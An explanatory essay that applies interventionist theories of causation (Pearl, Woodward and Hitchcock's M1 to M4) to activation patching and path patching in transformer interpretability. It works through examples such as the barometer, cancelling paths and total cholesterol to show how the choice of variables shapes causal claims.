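# Interventionist theories of causation applied to activation patching

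## Patching experiments and the interventionist theory of causation

Activation patching is an experimental technique for finding out how a neural network computes its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with values saved from a run on another input, and observes the effect on the output. The technique is standard in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by working out their internal computations. Researchers use it to support claims of the form "this part of the network causes that behaviour".

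Interventionism is a theory of what causal claims mean, and it comes from the philosophy of science and from work on causal modelling in computer science and statistics. Roughly, X causes Y if the right sort of manipulation of X would change Y, and most of the theory is about what counts as the right sort. Patching is a manipulation, but whether it is the right sort depends on the details of both the experiment and the theory.

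### One patching run, step by step

Nearly all recent large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position the network holds a vector (a long list of numbers), and much of the computation consists of adding to these vectors. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, picture the network as a set of parallel streams, one per position. The vector at a position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

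Each layer adds to the vector at each position in two ways. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector for every token, compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to get a set of weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network of artificial neurons, works on each position separately, using the vector there to compute what to add to it. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

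An activation consists of the numbers a network computes at some internal point while it processes one input. Activations can change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. A site is the place where a researcher changes an activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one attention head, or a single neuron.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". A patching experiment on it goes like this:

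1. Choose a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps everything else.
2. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. This is the source run.
3. Pick a site, for instance the output of one MLP layer at one token position.
4. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in". This is the base run. When the computation reaches the site, discard the value the model has just computed there and insert the saved one. Everything later in the network then runs as usual, starting from the altered value.
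5. Compare the output with what the model gives on the base prompt when nobody interferes.

Then the researcher repeats steps 3 to 5 for the next site, often sweeping across every layer and position.

The usual measure in step 5 is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose, for illustration, that it is +5 on the untouched Colosseum prompt, −5 on the Louvre prompt, and +2 on the patched run. The patch has moved the output 30% of the way towards the Louvre answer, which suggests that the site carries some of the information the model uses to tell the two landmarks apart.

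Researchers prefer logits to probabilities because the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, to which each component adds its output. A component's contribution to the logit difference is therefore about the same size regardless of the other components' outputs. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can fall either because the logit for "Paris" rose or because the logit for "Rome" fell, and a patch that simply damages the model tends to pull a large difference towards zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well.

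A positive patching result always reflects a difference between two prompts, so what a patch can detect depends on the choice of source prompt. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the prompt's language. It would miss the components that recall facts about landmarks, because both runs use them in the same way.

Many researchers call the runs "clean" and "corrupted" instead. The clean run shows the behaviour under study, and in the corrupted run that behaviour is missing or different. These words describe the prompts, while "base" and "source" describe the direction of copying, so either run can be the base or the source. Patching clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted values into a clean run (noising) tests whether the site is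 necessary to keep it. A site can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C, which works only if A and B both have their clean values. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, the results reverse.

Later sections also discuss two methods related to patching. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or a resampled value, to remove the information there. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation instead of replacing it.

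### Why not every manipulation counts

The idea that causes are means of changing their effects is old and intuitive, and experimenters have always liked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces it through several generations of philosophers, most of whom had trouble with the word "manipulate". Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Their standard illustration is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure makes the needle drop and also brings on a storm, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. If someone sets the needle by hand, the correlation should vanish, which shows that the needle does not cause storms.

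A free act is not enough to rule out confounding. If the experimenter checks the atmospheric pressure first and freely chooses to set the needle low whenever the pressure is low, the needle and the storm remain correlated, and Menzies and Price's test wrongly implies that the needle causes the storm.

Requiring that the act be independent of every other cause of storms is still not enough, as the placebo case shows. An experimenter gives an inert drug to a group of patients, and they recover faster because being treated helps them. Nothing was wrong with how the experimenter chose the patients, but the act of giving the drug affected their recovery by a route that bypassed the drug.

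In both cases the problem lay in the causal routes, and a purely natural process with the right routes would do as well as an experimenter. Later theorists therefore dropped the requirement of a free agent and defined interventions by their causal routes. They call a manipulation of X an intervention if it is surgical, meaning that any change it makes in Y comes about only through X.

### Pearl's version: replace one equation

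The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized this idea. In his causal models, each variable has one equation, which determines its value from its direct causes and an error term for everything left out. An intervention on X, written do(X = x), replaces X's equation with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This approach depends heavily on the assumption, usually called modularity, that one equation can be changed without changing the others.

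The do-operator distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. In the barometer case, a storm is more probable given an observed low reading than it is ordinarily. The probability of a storm given do(reading = low) is the ordinary probability, because under the new equation the reading no longer depends on the weather.

A small algebraic example in the encyclopedia entry shows why observation alone cannot settle such matters. Take the model

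- Y = aX + U
- Z = bX + cY + V

where U and V are error terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The pair made of the first equation and this new one has exactly the same solutions as the original pair, so no pattern of correlations among X, Y and Z can tell them apart. They still disagree about causes. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, the original model implies that raising Y by one unit through an intervention raises Z by 3. In the rewritten model, where Z = 7X + W, the same intervention leaves Z where it was. An interventionist holds that the correct causal model is the one that gets this prediction right.

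### Woodward and Hitchcock's four conditions

Pearl's definition requires an intervention on X to leave all other mechanisms intact, including any mechanism linking X to Y. This is awkward because the experiment is supposed to discover whether such a mechanism exists. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore defined an intervention I on X as always being *with respect to* Y, and required it to meet four conditions that do not specify whether X affects Y.

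- **M1.** I is the only thing that determines X, and the earlier causes of X lose their hold on it. Someone who clamps the barometer needle satisfies M1, because the air pressure no longer moves it.
- **M2.** I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. This rules out the placebo case.
- **M3.** Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. This rules out the experimenter who checks the pressure before setting the needle.
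- **M4.** I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, except for those that lie on the path from I through X to Y. If a clinic takes patients off their other medicine on the day it starts them on the drug, nobody can say which change made them better.

A manipulation that meets all four conditions is an ideal intervention. M1 also has a softer form, relevant to steering, in which the experimenter changes X without cutting it off from its causes.

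Using ideal interventions, one can define the causal effect of X on Y as the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to x, minus the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to x′, with the same background circumstances B. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, X is a cause of Y in B in a deterministic system if and only if this difference is non-zero for some pair of values.

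A patching result closely fits that definition. Let x be the activation from the source run, x′ the activation the base run would have had without the patch, and B the base prompt together with everything upstream and alongside the site. The patched logit difference minus the unpatched one is then the causal effect, provided the patch is an ideal intervention. Because the definition requires a difference only "for some pair" of values "in B", a single patch that changes the output is enough to show that the site is a cause on that prompt. A patch that changes nothing shows only that this pair of values makes no difference there.

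### A circle, but a harmless one

All four conditions use causal language, since they refer to what determines X, routes to Y and causes of I. So nobody can use them to explain causation to someone who has no causal notions, and interventionists do not claim otherwise. Menzies and Price had hoped to explain causation in non-causal terms, starting from our direct experience of acting, and most of the theory's early critics judged it by whether it did so.

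The interventionist theory can be informative without reducing causation to non-causal terms. To check whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, an experimenter has to know what sets X and whether I can affect Y other than through X, but not whether X causes Y. The experimenter can combine this causal knowledge with an observed change to learn a new causal fact, as in ordinary experiments. The circularity would be vicious only if the conditions for an intervention assumed an answer to whether X causes Y.

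Interventionism is also a substantive theory, since it conflicts with rival theories about particular cases. If a gardener fails to water a plant and the plant dies, interventionism counts the failure as a cause, because watering would have changed the outcome. Theories that require a continuous physical process from cause to effect, with some transfer of energy or momentum, rule this out.

A researcher must therefore bring causal knowledge to a patching experiment. Some of it comes from the network's architecture, which is fully known. The rest is knowledge of what the activation at a site represents, which can't be read from the architecture.

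### Setting a value, and being able to change it

Interventionists disagree about the sense in which an intervention has to be possible. On the more permissive view, which fits Pearl's formalism, it is enough to write the new value into the model and compute what follows. The encyclopedia entry calls this a setting intervention. On the stricter view, a causal claim is true only if the intervention is possible in some non-trivial sense.

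An intervention can be "possible" in this sense even if nobody could carry it out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, yet any physical process that shifted the moon, such as moving another massive body near it, would probably disturb the tides directly and so violate M2. Woodward answers that we can use Newtonian theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull changed and nothing else did, and that this is enough. The stricter reading does exclude changes that make no sense. Suppose a variable "animal" has the values lizard, kitten and raven. Nobody has a coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten while it remains the same creature, so on this reading being a kitten does not cause warm-bloodedness. On the setting reading it does, because one can write the equation and change the variable's value.

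According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Alexander Reutlinger has argued that the setting notion, or something very like it, does everything useful that Woodward's stricter notion does. The dispute is hard to settle in general, and each side can point to cases where the other's verdict looks odd.

Anyone with access to a neural network's internals can set an activation vector to any value, so setting it is possible in every sense. This solves only part of the problem, because researchers usually want to make claims about concepts, for example that the model's representation of the subject as plural causes it to choose a plural verb. It is much less clear what it would mean to change that representation and leave the rest of the sentence's representation alone, and here the stricter reading imposes some constraint.

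### How the theory came to neural networks

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) takes its method from Pearl's work on mediation, the study of how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable. In the textbook case, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which then affects the disease. Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads as intermediate variables, like the aspirin in this example. Their case study was gender bias, mainly in versions of the language model GPT-2, and their worked example starts from the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect, defined as the proportional change in the ratio, is about 92.6.

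To find how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they split it into a direct and an indirect effect. For the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. For the indirect effect, they keep the word "nurse" but give the neuron the value it would have had under "man". The second procedure is a patching run, with "nurse" as the base and "man" as the source. Most of the effect passed through relatively few components.

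They also noticed that patching has an advantage over clinical trials, which have to compare groups because no one can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. A network can process the same sentence twice, once with the intervention and once without.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", so the usual difficulties of causal inference that come from unobserved variables do not arise. Their challenge is to connect what happens inside a network to a simpler causal model that a person can understand, a relation they call causal abstraction. They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. To test the hypothesis that one site holds the sum of the first two, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) but insert at that site the activation from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis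 is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A sequel led by Geiger, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), names "formal interventionist theories of causality" as one of its two foundations.

Activation patching fits Pearl's formalism. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are layers of hidden activations, and Y is the output. Setting a neuron in H₂ to zero replaces part of the second equation, and patching replaces the value of H₁ or H₂ for one run.

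Millière and Buckner connect patching experiments to Woodward's account of direct causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while every other variable in the system is held fixed. Holding the other variables fixed matters when X affects Y along two routes that cancel out. Suppose Y = aX + cZ and Z = bX, with a = −bc. Then intervening on X without holding Z fixed never changes Y, but intervening on X while holding Z fixed does, so X is a direct cause of Y.

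They mainly criticize probing, in which a researcher trains a separate classifier to read a property off a network's activations. They compare a successful probe to someone who works out which block letters fell into a pond from the ripples, which carry that information even though the pond doesn't use it. To show that a network uses what a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the network. They argue that neuroscientists do the same when they knock out a gene or stimulate a brain region, though with far less control.

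The chapter acknowledges that the methods need full access to a model's internals, that many of them take a lot of compute, and that some results may be "interpretability illusions" that arise from spurious features or causal dependencies. It does not check patching against M1 to M4 one by one. Instead, it treats the match between the experiments and the theory as close enough to justify the approach. That was reasonable for an introduction, but it leaves open whether patching satisfies each condition.

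Interpretability researchers have mostly skipped that question. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), when they call a method causal they typically mean only that it forces a component to take a value it would not have taken on that input. This requirement is much weaker than the four conditions, since the barometer and the placebo would both meet it. The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) nonetheless states that patching supports "definitive causal claims". Some practitioners are more skeptical. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a researcher who has worked on patching describes a pattern that recurred from 2022 to 2025, in which someone proposes an intervention to locate or explain something in a language model and later work finds that it did not measure what people thought.

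Researchers can use M1 to M4 to describe what might have gone wrong in such cases, but only after specifying what X is. If X is the vector at a site, the patch overwrites X directly. But if X is the landmark, the gender of the subject, or the sum of two numbers, the patch changes X only by replacing the vector, which also changes whatever else the vector encodes.

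## Does replacing an activation count as an ideal intervention?

Let X be the vector a network computes at one site, such as the output of one attention head at one token position, treated as a list of numbers with no meaning attached. Let Y be the logit difference at the end of the run. Let the intervention I be the step in the code that replaces the base run's vector with the one saved from the source run. With these variables, anyone who knows how a transformer computes can check M1 to M4 directly.

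### One patched run, condition by condition

M1 requires that I alone determine X. The earlier layers still compute a value for X during the base run, but the code discards it, so they don't affect what the rest of the network receives from the site. In Pearl's terms, this replaces the equation for X with a constant. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls such replacements hard interventions and counts swaps between runs as an important class of them.

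An operation called "activation patching" may not satisfy M1, because researchers use the term loosely. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), some apply it to operations that are closer to steering, which meets only the softer form of M1. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) writes do(v = v′) for patching, clamping and zero-ablation, but uses a more general notation for steering and other changes that do not fix the target at a specific value.

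M2 rules out any effect of the patch on the output that bypasses X. The patch only overwrites one block of memory, so it has no counterpart to the placebo effect of giving someone a pill. Mechanistic Validity's *Woodward Interventionism*, an unsigned web page, raises the possible objection that setting a component to exactly zero may trigger nonlinear changes downstream, which it classes as a confounding path. One example is a change in layer normalization, which rescales a vector before the next component uses it. But the normalization after the site takes X as part of its input, so if it behaves differently, that is because X changed, and the effect is on the route from X to Y. It is fair to worry that zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs, but that concerns the value X receives, not the route by which the patch acts.

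M3 rules out common causes of the patch and the output Y. The source prompt enters the base run only as the inserted vector, so it has no other way to affect Y. The researcher's choice of prompts is a more plausible candidate for a common cause. The researcher wrote "The Louvre is in" to match "The Colosseum is in", so a single decision settled both the inserted value and everything else in the base run. This resembles an experimenter checking the air pressure before setting the barometer needle.

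It does no harm in a single comparison, because the researcher runs the same base prompt with and without the patch. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out, the network adds no randomness of its own, so the prompt and the intervention together fix the output. Since the prompt is the same in both runs, only X can account for a difference between them. The barometer experimenter, by contrast, was misled by comparing days that differed in atmospheric pressure.

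M4 requires the causes of Y that are not on the path from X to Y to keep their values. When X is one head's output, these causes include the other heads in the same layer, the vectors at other positions, and the skip connection, which carries the existing vector past the layer so that the layer only adds to it. The network computes all of these from the base prompt, and the patch does not change them. Components in later layers do change, both at the patched position and, through attention, at later positions. M4 allows this because they change only as a result of the change in X.

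Patches to large sites can meet the four conditions just as patches to small ones can. If a researcher patches the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position, the patch meets all four, but the result is uninformative because the later layers have no other input and the output must equal the source run's output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes the full residual vector as a bottleneck of this kind and notes that such coarse units are hard to interpret.

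For a raw activation vector, on one base prompt, a full patch is therefore an ideal intervention.

### Averages over prompt pairs

Published results usually average over many prompts. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each base prompt of this kind, they built a source prompt from the same template with three unrelated names, and averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs. This matching makes the inserted value depend on the base prompt, which varies across the pairs.

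Suppose the base prompts come in two templates, T = 0 and T = 1, and the output is Y = T, so X has no effect. Suppose also that the activation at the site records the template, and that each source prompt shares its base prompt's template. The inserted value then always equals T, so it correlates perfectly with the output across the patched runs even though X has no effect. Subtracting each base prompt's unpatched output removes this correlation, since T − T = 0 for every pair. Patching studies normally take this difference, so matching does not mislead researchers about whether X has an effect.

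Matching can still change the size of the average. Now let Y = 4TX, with X = 0 in every unpatched base run, and let the two templates be equally common. If the matched source prompts have X = 1 whenever T = 1 and X = 0 whenever T = 0, the patch changes the output by 4 on half the pairs and by 0 on the rest, so the average is 2. If the researcher instead draws source prompts without regard to the template, and X = 1 in half of them under each template, the patch changes the output by 4 on only a quarter of the pairs, so the average is 1. Both are correct averages of real causal effects, but over different populations of pairs.

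Random assignment is the usual way to satisfy M3 across cases. In *Direct Cause*, the philosopher Eberhardt gives an example in which people's wine drinking and rate of heart disease both vary with socio-economic status. Assigning people to drink wine at random breaks the link between status and drinking. A patching researcher could likewise pair prompts at random, but the inserted vector would then differ from the original in many ways at once, whereas Wang and colleagues used three-name prompts to change the names and keep the grammar.

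A more practical answer is to state which population of input pairs the claim covers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) makes the joint distribution over pairs part of the hypothesis under test, so a claim tested on matched pairs applies only to matched pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* bounds the sampling error in averages over such a distribution. For a score between 0 and 1, its simplest bound requires 738 independently drawn pairs, with the number fixed in advance, to estimate the true average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

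Averages can also hide effects of opposite sign. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. A component that favours common words will look important on these prompts. Adding versions that ask which animal is smaller makes its contributions cancel, which is useful if the researcher cares only about knowledge of animals. But cancellation can also make a bad explanation look good if the explanation makes the network's predictions better on some inputs and worse on others. Their main measure therefore averages the size of each discrepancy, regardless of direction.

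### Drugs, lesions and optogenetics

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect*, their study of a language model, that ablation has "appealing parallels to standard methodologies in neuroscience". But neuroscientists' tools have trouble meeting some conditions for an ideal intervention that a patch meets easily.

A drug reaches much of the brain and often binds to more than one type of receptor. If behaviour changes, the drug may have caused the change by acting outside the region under study, contrary to M2. Most drugs also raise or lower neurons' activity without disconnecting them from their inputs, so they fail M1 in its strict form.

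A brain lesion disconnects a region, but it may also cut fibres that only pass through on their way elsewhere. The rest of the brain may reorganize in the following weeks, so the experimenter is no longer studying the original brain minus one part. By contrast, a network's weights stay fixed during a patched run. Later components may produce different outputs because of the patch, but they compute them with the same equations as before.

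Optogenetics is the neuroscience method closest to activation patching. Researchers make selected neurons sensitive to light, then use a laser to switch one cell type in one place on or off for milliseconds at a time. But the light can warm the tissue, and stimulating a cell's outgoing fibre can send signals backwards and into its other branches. Exciting neurons with light also usually adds to the activity their own inputs produce instead of replacing it, so it resembles steering more than patching.

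M3 is also harder to meet in a brain. Neuroscientists, like clinical trial researchers, have to compare separate cases and rely on randomization to balance everything else. McGrath and colleagues describe the difficulties of causal analysis in neural networks as almost the opposite of the usual ones. Researchers know the causal model "with complete certainty", can read every variable at once and can chain as many interventions as they like, but the individual parameters have no obvious meaning.

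### When effects cancel

An ideal intervention on X reveals whether X affects Y, but not by which route, and one route can undo another. Take a network with three variables: h, the output of an attention head; m, the output of a component in a later layer; and y, the final score. The equations are

- m = h
- y = 2h − 2m

On the base prompt h = 0, so m and y are 0 as well. The source run supplies h = 1.

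| Experiment | h | m | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch h to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch h to 1 and hold m at 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave h at 0 and set m to 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The second row gives the total effect of h on y, which is 0. The patch was a perfect intervention, but y did not change because m rose with h and subtracted exactly what h had added. Holding m at its base value gives a direct effect of 2, and the last row gives the indirect effect through m, −2. In a linear model like this one, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to compute a component's indirect effect, subtracting its direct effect from its total effect.

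The total effect is the right number for someone who plans to delete the head, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know how the network produces its answer.

Large models show something similar, though less tidy. McGrath and colleagues measured how much each layer contributes directly to the score of the model's preferred next token, and how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. They expected the second number to be at least as large as the first, because removing a layer also disturbs the layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. Part of the explanation was that MLPs late in the network push the preferred token's score down, and push less when an attention layer that supports the token is missing. (Other attention layers also stepped up their contributions after an ablation, which is a different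 phenomenon from cancellation.)

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on multiple-choice questions. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, but hypothesised that later parts of the model reduce scores that are too strong. They also mentioned possible artefacts of mixing activations from two prompts. Conversely, head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect mainly because it supplies information to other heads, which then promote the correct letter.

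### Woodward's direct causes and path patching

Patching h while holding m at 0 is Woodward's test for a direct cause. His full 2003 definition, which Eberhardt quotes, adds two qualifications to the short version that Millière and Buckner use. First, X is a direct cause of Y only relative to a set of variables V. Second, it is enough that X makes a difference to Y when other interventions hold the remaining variables in V fixed at some value.

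Both qualifications matter for networks. If V contains only x and z, x may be a direct cause of z, but adding an intermediate variable y can make it an indirect one. In Eberhardt's example of a car with a dead battery, filling the tank does not help the motor start. The fuel level is still a direct cause because the definition only requires it to make a difference "at some value" of the other variables, and it does when the battery is charged.

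Path patching is a way of carrying out this kind of experiment in a transformer. Ordinary patching lets the new value reach everything downstream, while path patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, lets it reach one target component only. It can therefore distinguish a component that influences another directly from one that does so through a third, a difference that ordinary patching cannot show. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, proceed as follows:

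1. Run the model on the base prompt and on the source prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the base prompt again. Give the sending head its source value and hold every other attention head at its base value. Let the MLPs and layer normalizations recompute.
3. Save the value that the receiving component's input takes in this run.
4. Run the base prompt once more, insert only that saved value at the receiver, and let everything after it run normally.

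When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the head's direct effect on the output. Step 2 holds the other variables fixed, as Woodward's definition requires. Lieberum and colleagues use a shortcut. Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, they take the receiver's input, subtract the sender's base output and add its source output. Suppose B = f(A, C), where C also depends on A. The shortcut computes f(A′, C), with the new value of A and the old value of C. Setting A to A′ while holding C fixed gives the same B.

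Wang and colleagues used path patching to the output on the "Mary and John" sentences. They found three heads whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference, which averaged 3.56 in the intact model, and two whose replacement raised it. They then used the queries of the three helpful heads as the receivers. Four earlier heads mattered at this step, and the evidence suggested that they directed attention away from the repeated name, "John".

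Their "direct" effects are direct only relative to attention heads, because their V excludes MLPs. If m in the toy model is an MLP, step 2 recomputes it, so y stays at 0 and the measured direct effect is 0. If m is another attention head, the procedure holds it at 0 and the measured direct effect is 2. Both results are correct, but a reported direct effect is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which variables stayed fixed.

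Path patching also falls short of Woodward's definition because it holds the other components at their values on the base prompt, while the definition allows any values. A positive result therefore establishes direct causation, but a null result may miss a direct cause whose effect appears only when the other components have different values. Similarly, filling a car's fuel tank doesn't help it start if the battery is dead, even though the car needs fuel to start.

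Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the technique from single connections to arbitrary sets of paths. Take a network with two layers and skip connections, G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own label yields

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

and the researcher can now change the input along one path and keep it along the others. This clears up a puzzle about path patching. Sending two different values of one activation to two different readers is not an intervention on any variable in the original model, because a variable has one value at a time. In the expanded model the copies are separate variables, and changing one of them is an ordinary intervention. The result is a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

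Their method can also show that a good explanation is incomplete. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", language models tend to predict "athan". In the standard account, an attention head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and a later "induction head" uses that mark to find what followed the earlier "N" and copies it. In a two-layer model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fed unrelated text along every path into the induction heads that this account treats as unimportant. The account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%.

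A chain of direct effects need not produce a total effect, either. Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, which causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive. But the boulder made no difference to whether the hiker survived. Circuit studies that keep only the components with an effect on the final output can therefore miss how the network builds its intermediate results. One such study of the small model Pythia 70M had found a component that promotes the next item in a sequence, without showing what activates it. Mueller used that component's activation as Y and found earlier components that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

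Woodward's definition has a known difficulty, which Eberhardt demonstrates with two small probabilistic models. In the first, x is a direct cause of z, and in the second, x affects z only through y. Both models also contain two unobserved variables, u and v. The models give identical results under passive observation and under every randomized experiment on one or two of x, y and z. They differ only in experiments that also set u and v. With u, v and y all fixed at 1, changing x from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of z from 0.8 to 0.65 in the first model and leaves it at 0.8 in the second. Eberhardt notes that no such example exists when all causal influences are observed. A researcher who works with a network's full set of activations does observe all of them.

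### What the code had already settled

Interventionism was designed for cases where nobody knows the equations, and an experimenter manipulates X to find out whether a causal graph should have an arrow from X to Y. In activation patching, the arrows are known before the experiment begins. Lieberum and colleagues treat every attention head as connected to every later component, because the residual stream links them all. Woodward counts X as a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while the other variables are held fixed at some value. Nearly all of these connections will count as direct causation by that definition, since it would be surprising if no change to a head, under any setting of the other components, altered what a later one computes.

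Patching a raw activation vector evaluates a known function at a new point. This is useful because nobody can tell from billions of weights which connections matter on a given set of prompts, or by how much, and patching measures that. But it does not discover a causal relation in the way a drug trial does, and satisfying M1 to M4 does not support any claim about what the vector means.

Lieberum and colleagues found that patching 45 components together was enough to recover almost all of the model's performance on the multiple-choice task, but they could only partly explain what some of the attention heads among them use to find the correct letter. Their best candidate was an item's place in a list, such as "third option". When they replaced the labels A to D with random letters, this accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour.

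## Which variables the causal claim is about

M1 to M4 do not help decide whether the variable those heads' output stands for is "third option" or some other property of the answer, because all four conditions start from an X and a Y that someone has already chosen. Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the standard causal-modelling framework assumes the chosen variables suit the inquiry and has no procedure for checking that they do. On an interventionist account, the same system can show a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect, depending on the variables a researcher uses to describe it.

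### Total cholesterol

The usual example goes back to a 2004 paper by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, and Dong presents it as a clinical trial. Patients follow diets that keep total cholesterol high in one group and medium in another. The medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. The trial does not support the conclusion that lowering total cholesterol prevents heart disease, because total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A patient can reach a medium total with a medium amount of each, or with a lot of LDL and little HDL.

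Suppose, for the sake of a calculation, that risk = LDL − HDL, and that total = LDL + HDL. There are many ways to raise the total by 10:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| +5 | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| +30 | −20 | +10 | +50 |

Suppose total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and risk rises by one unit per unit of LDL and falls by one unit per unit of HDL. If an intervention raises the total by 10 and LDL changes by d, HDL has to change by 10 − d, so risk changes by 2d − 10, which can be any number. This is true even if the intervention is surgical, with no confounding and no side effects. A trial of "raising total cholesterol" therefore measures the average effect of whatever mixture of LDL and HDL changes its diet produced, and another diet would give a different answer. *Causal Abstraction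 Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes the sum as a lossy representation because it merges states that have different effects.

The ambiguity disappears once the variable set includes a second variable alongside total cholesterol. If the variables are total and HDL, then raising the total by 10 while holding HDL fixed means raising LDL, and risk goes up by 10. If they are total and LDL, HDL rises instead and risk goes down by 10. If they are total and the difference LDL − HDL, both substances rise by 5 and risk stays the same. So the effect of total cholesterol depends on which other variables are in the set, even for the same patient.

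This applies to neural networks too. Suppose LDL and HDL are two neurons, and a researcher patches the activation along the direction "total", leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged, as is usual. The perpendicular direction is the difference, so the patch raises both neurons by 5 and the output doesn't change. The researcher correctly reports no effect for that set of variables, but the report would badly mislead someone who can only change one neuron at a time.

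### What makes a variable a good one

In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and he defends several criteria for choosing them. Four criteria from the interventionist literature are useful here.

- **Unambiguous interventions.** Setting the variable to a given value should have one effect on Y, however one goes about it. Total cholesterol fails this.
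- **Independent fixability.** It should be possible to set each variable in the set to any of its values whatever the others are. A set that contains LDL, HDL and the total fails, since nobody can change the total while holding the other two still.
- **Proportionality.** The cause should carry just enough detail for its effect. If a car left the road on a bend at 50 mph and would have done so at any speed over 30, "it was going over 30" is a better-fitting cause than "it was going 50".
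- **Stability.** The relation should survive changes in the background. Tickling makes people laugh in many circumstances, though not when they are very angry or in a coma.

Dong proposes a looser test. An intervention on X is well-defined for a study if the effect of X on Y is determinate under conceivable ideal interventions, and if the researchers can identify that effect from the intervention they actually have. On this account, a variable can be suitable for one purpose but not another. Total cholesterol, for example, may have a determinate effect on some other health outcome. Dong therefore thinks researchers should ask "Should we use X as a cause in this study?" instead of "Is X a cause?"

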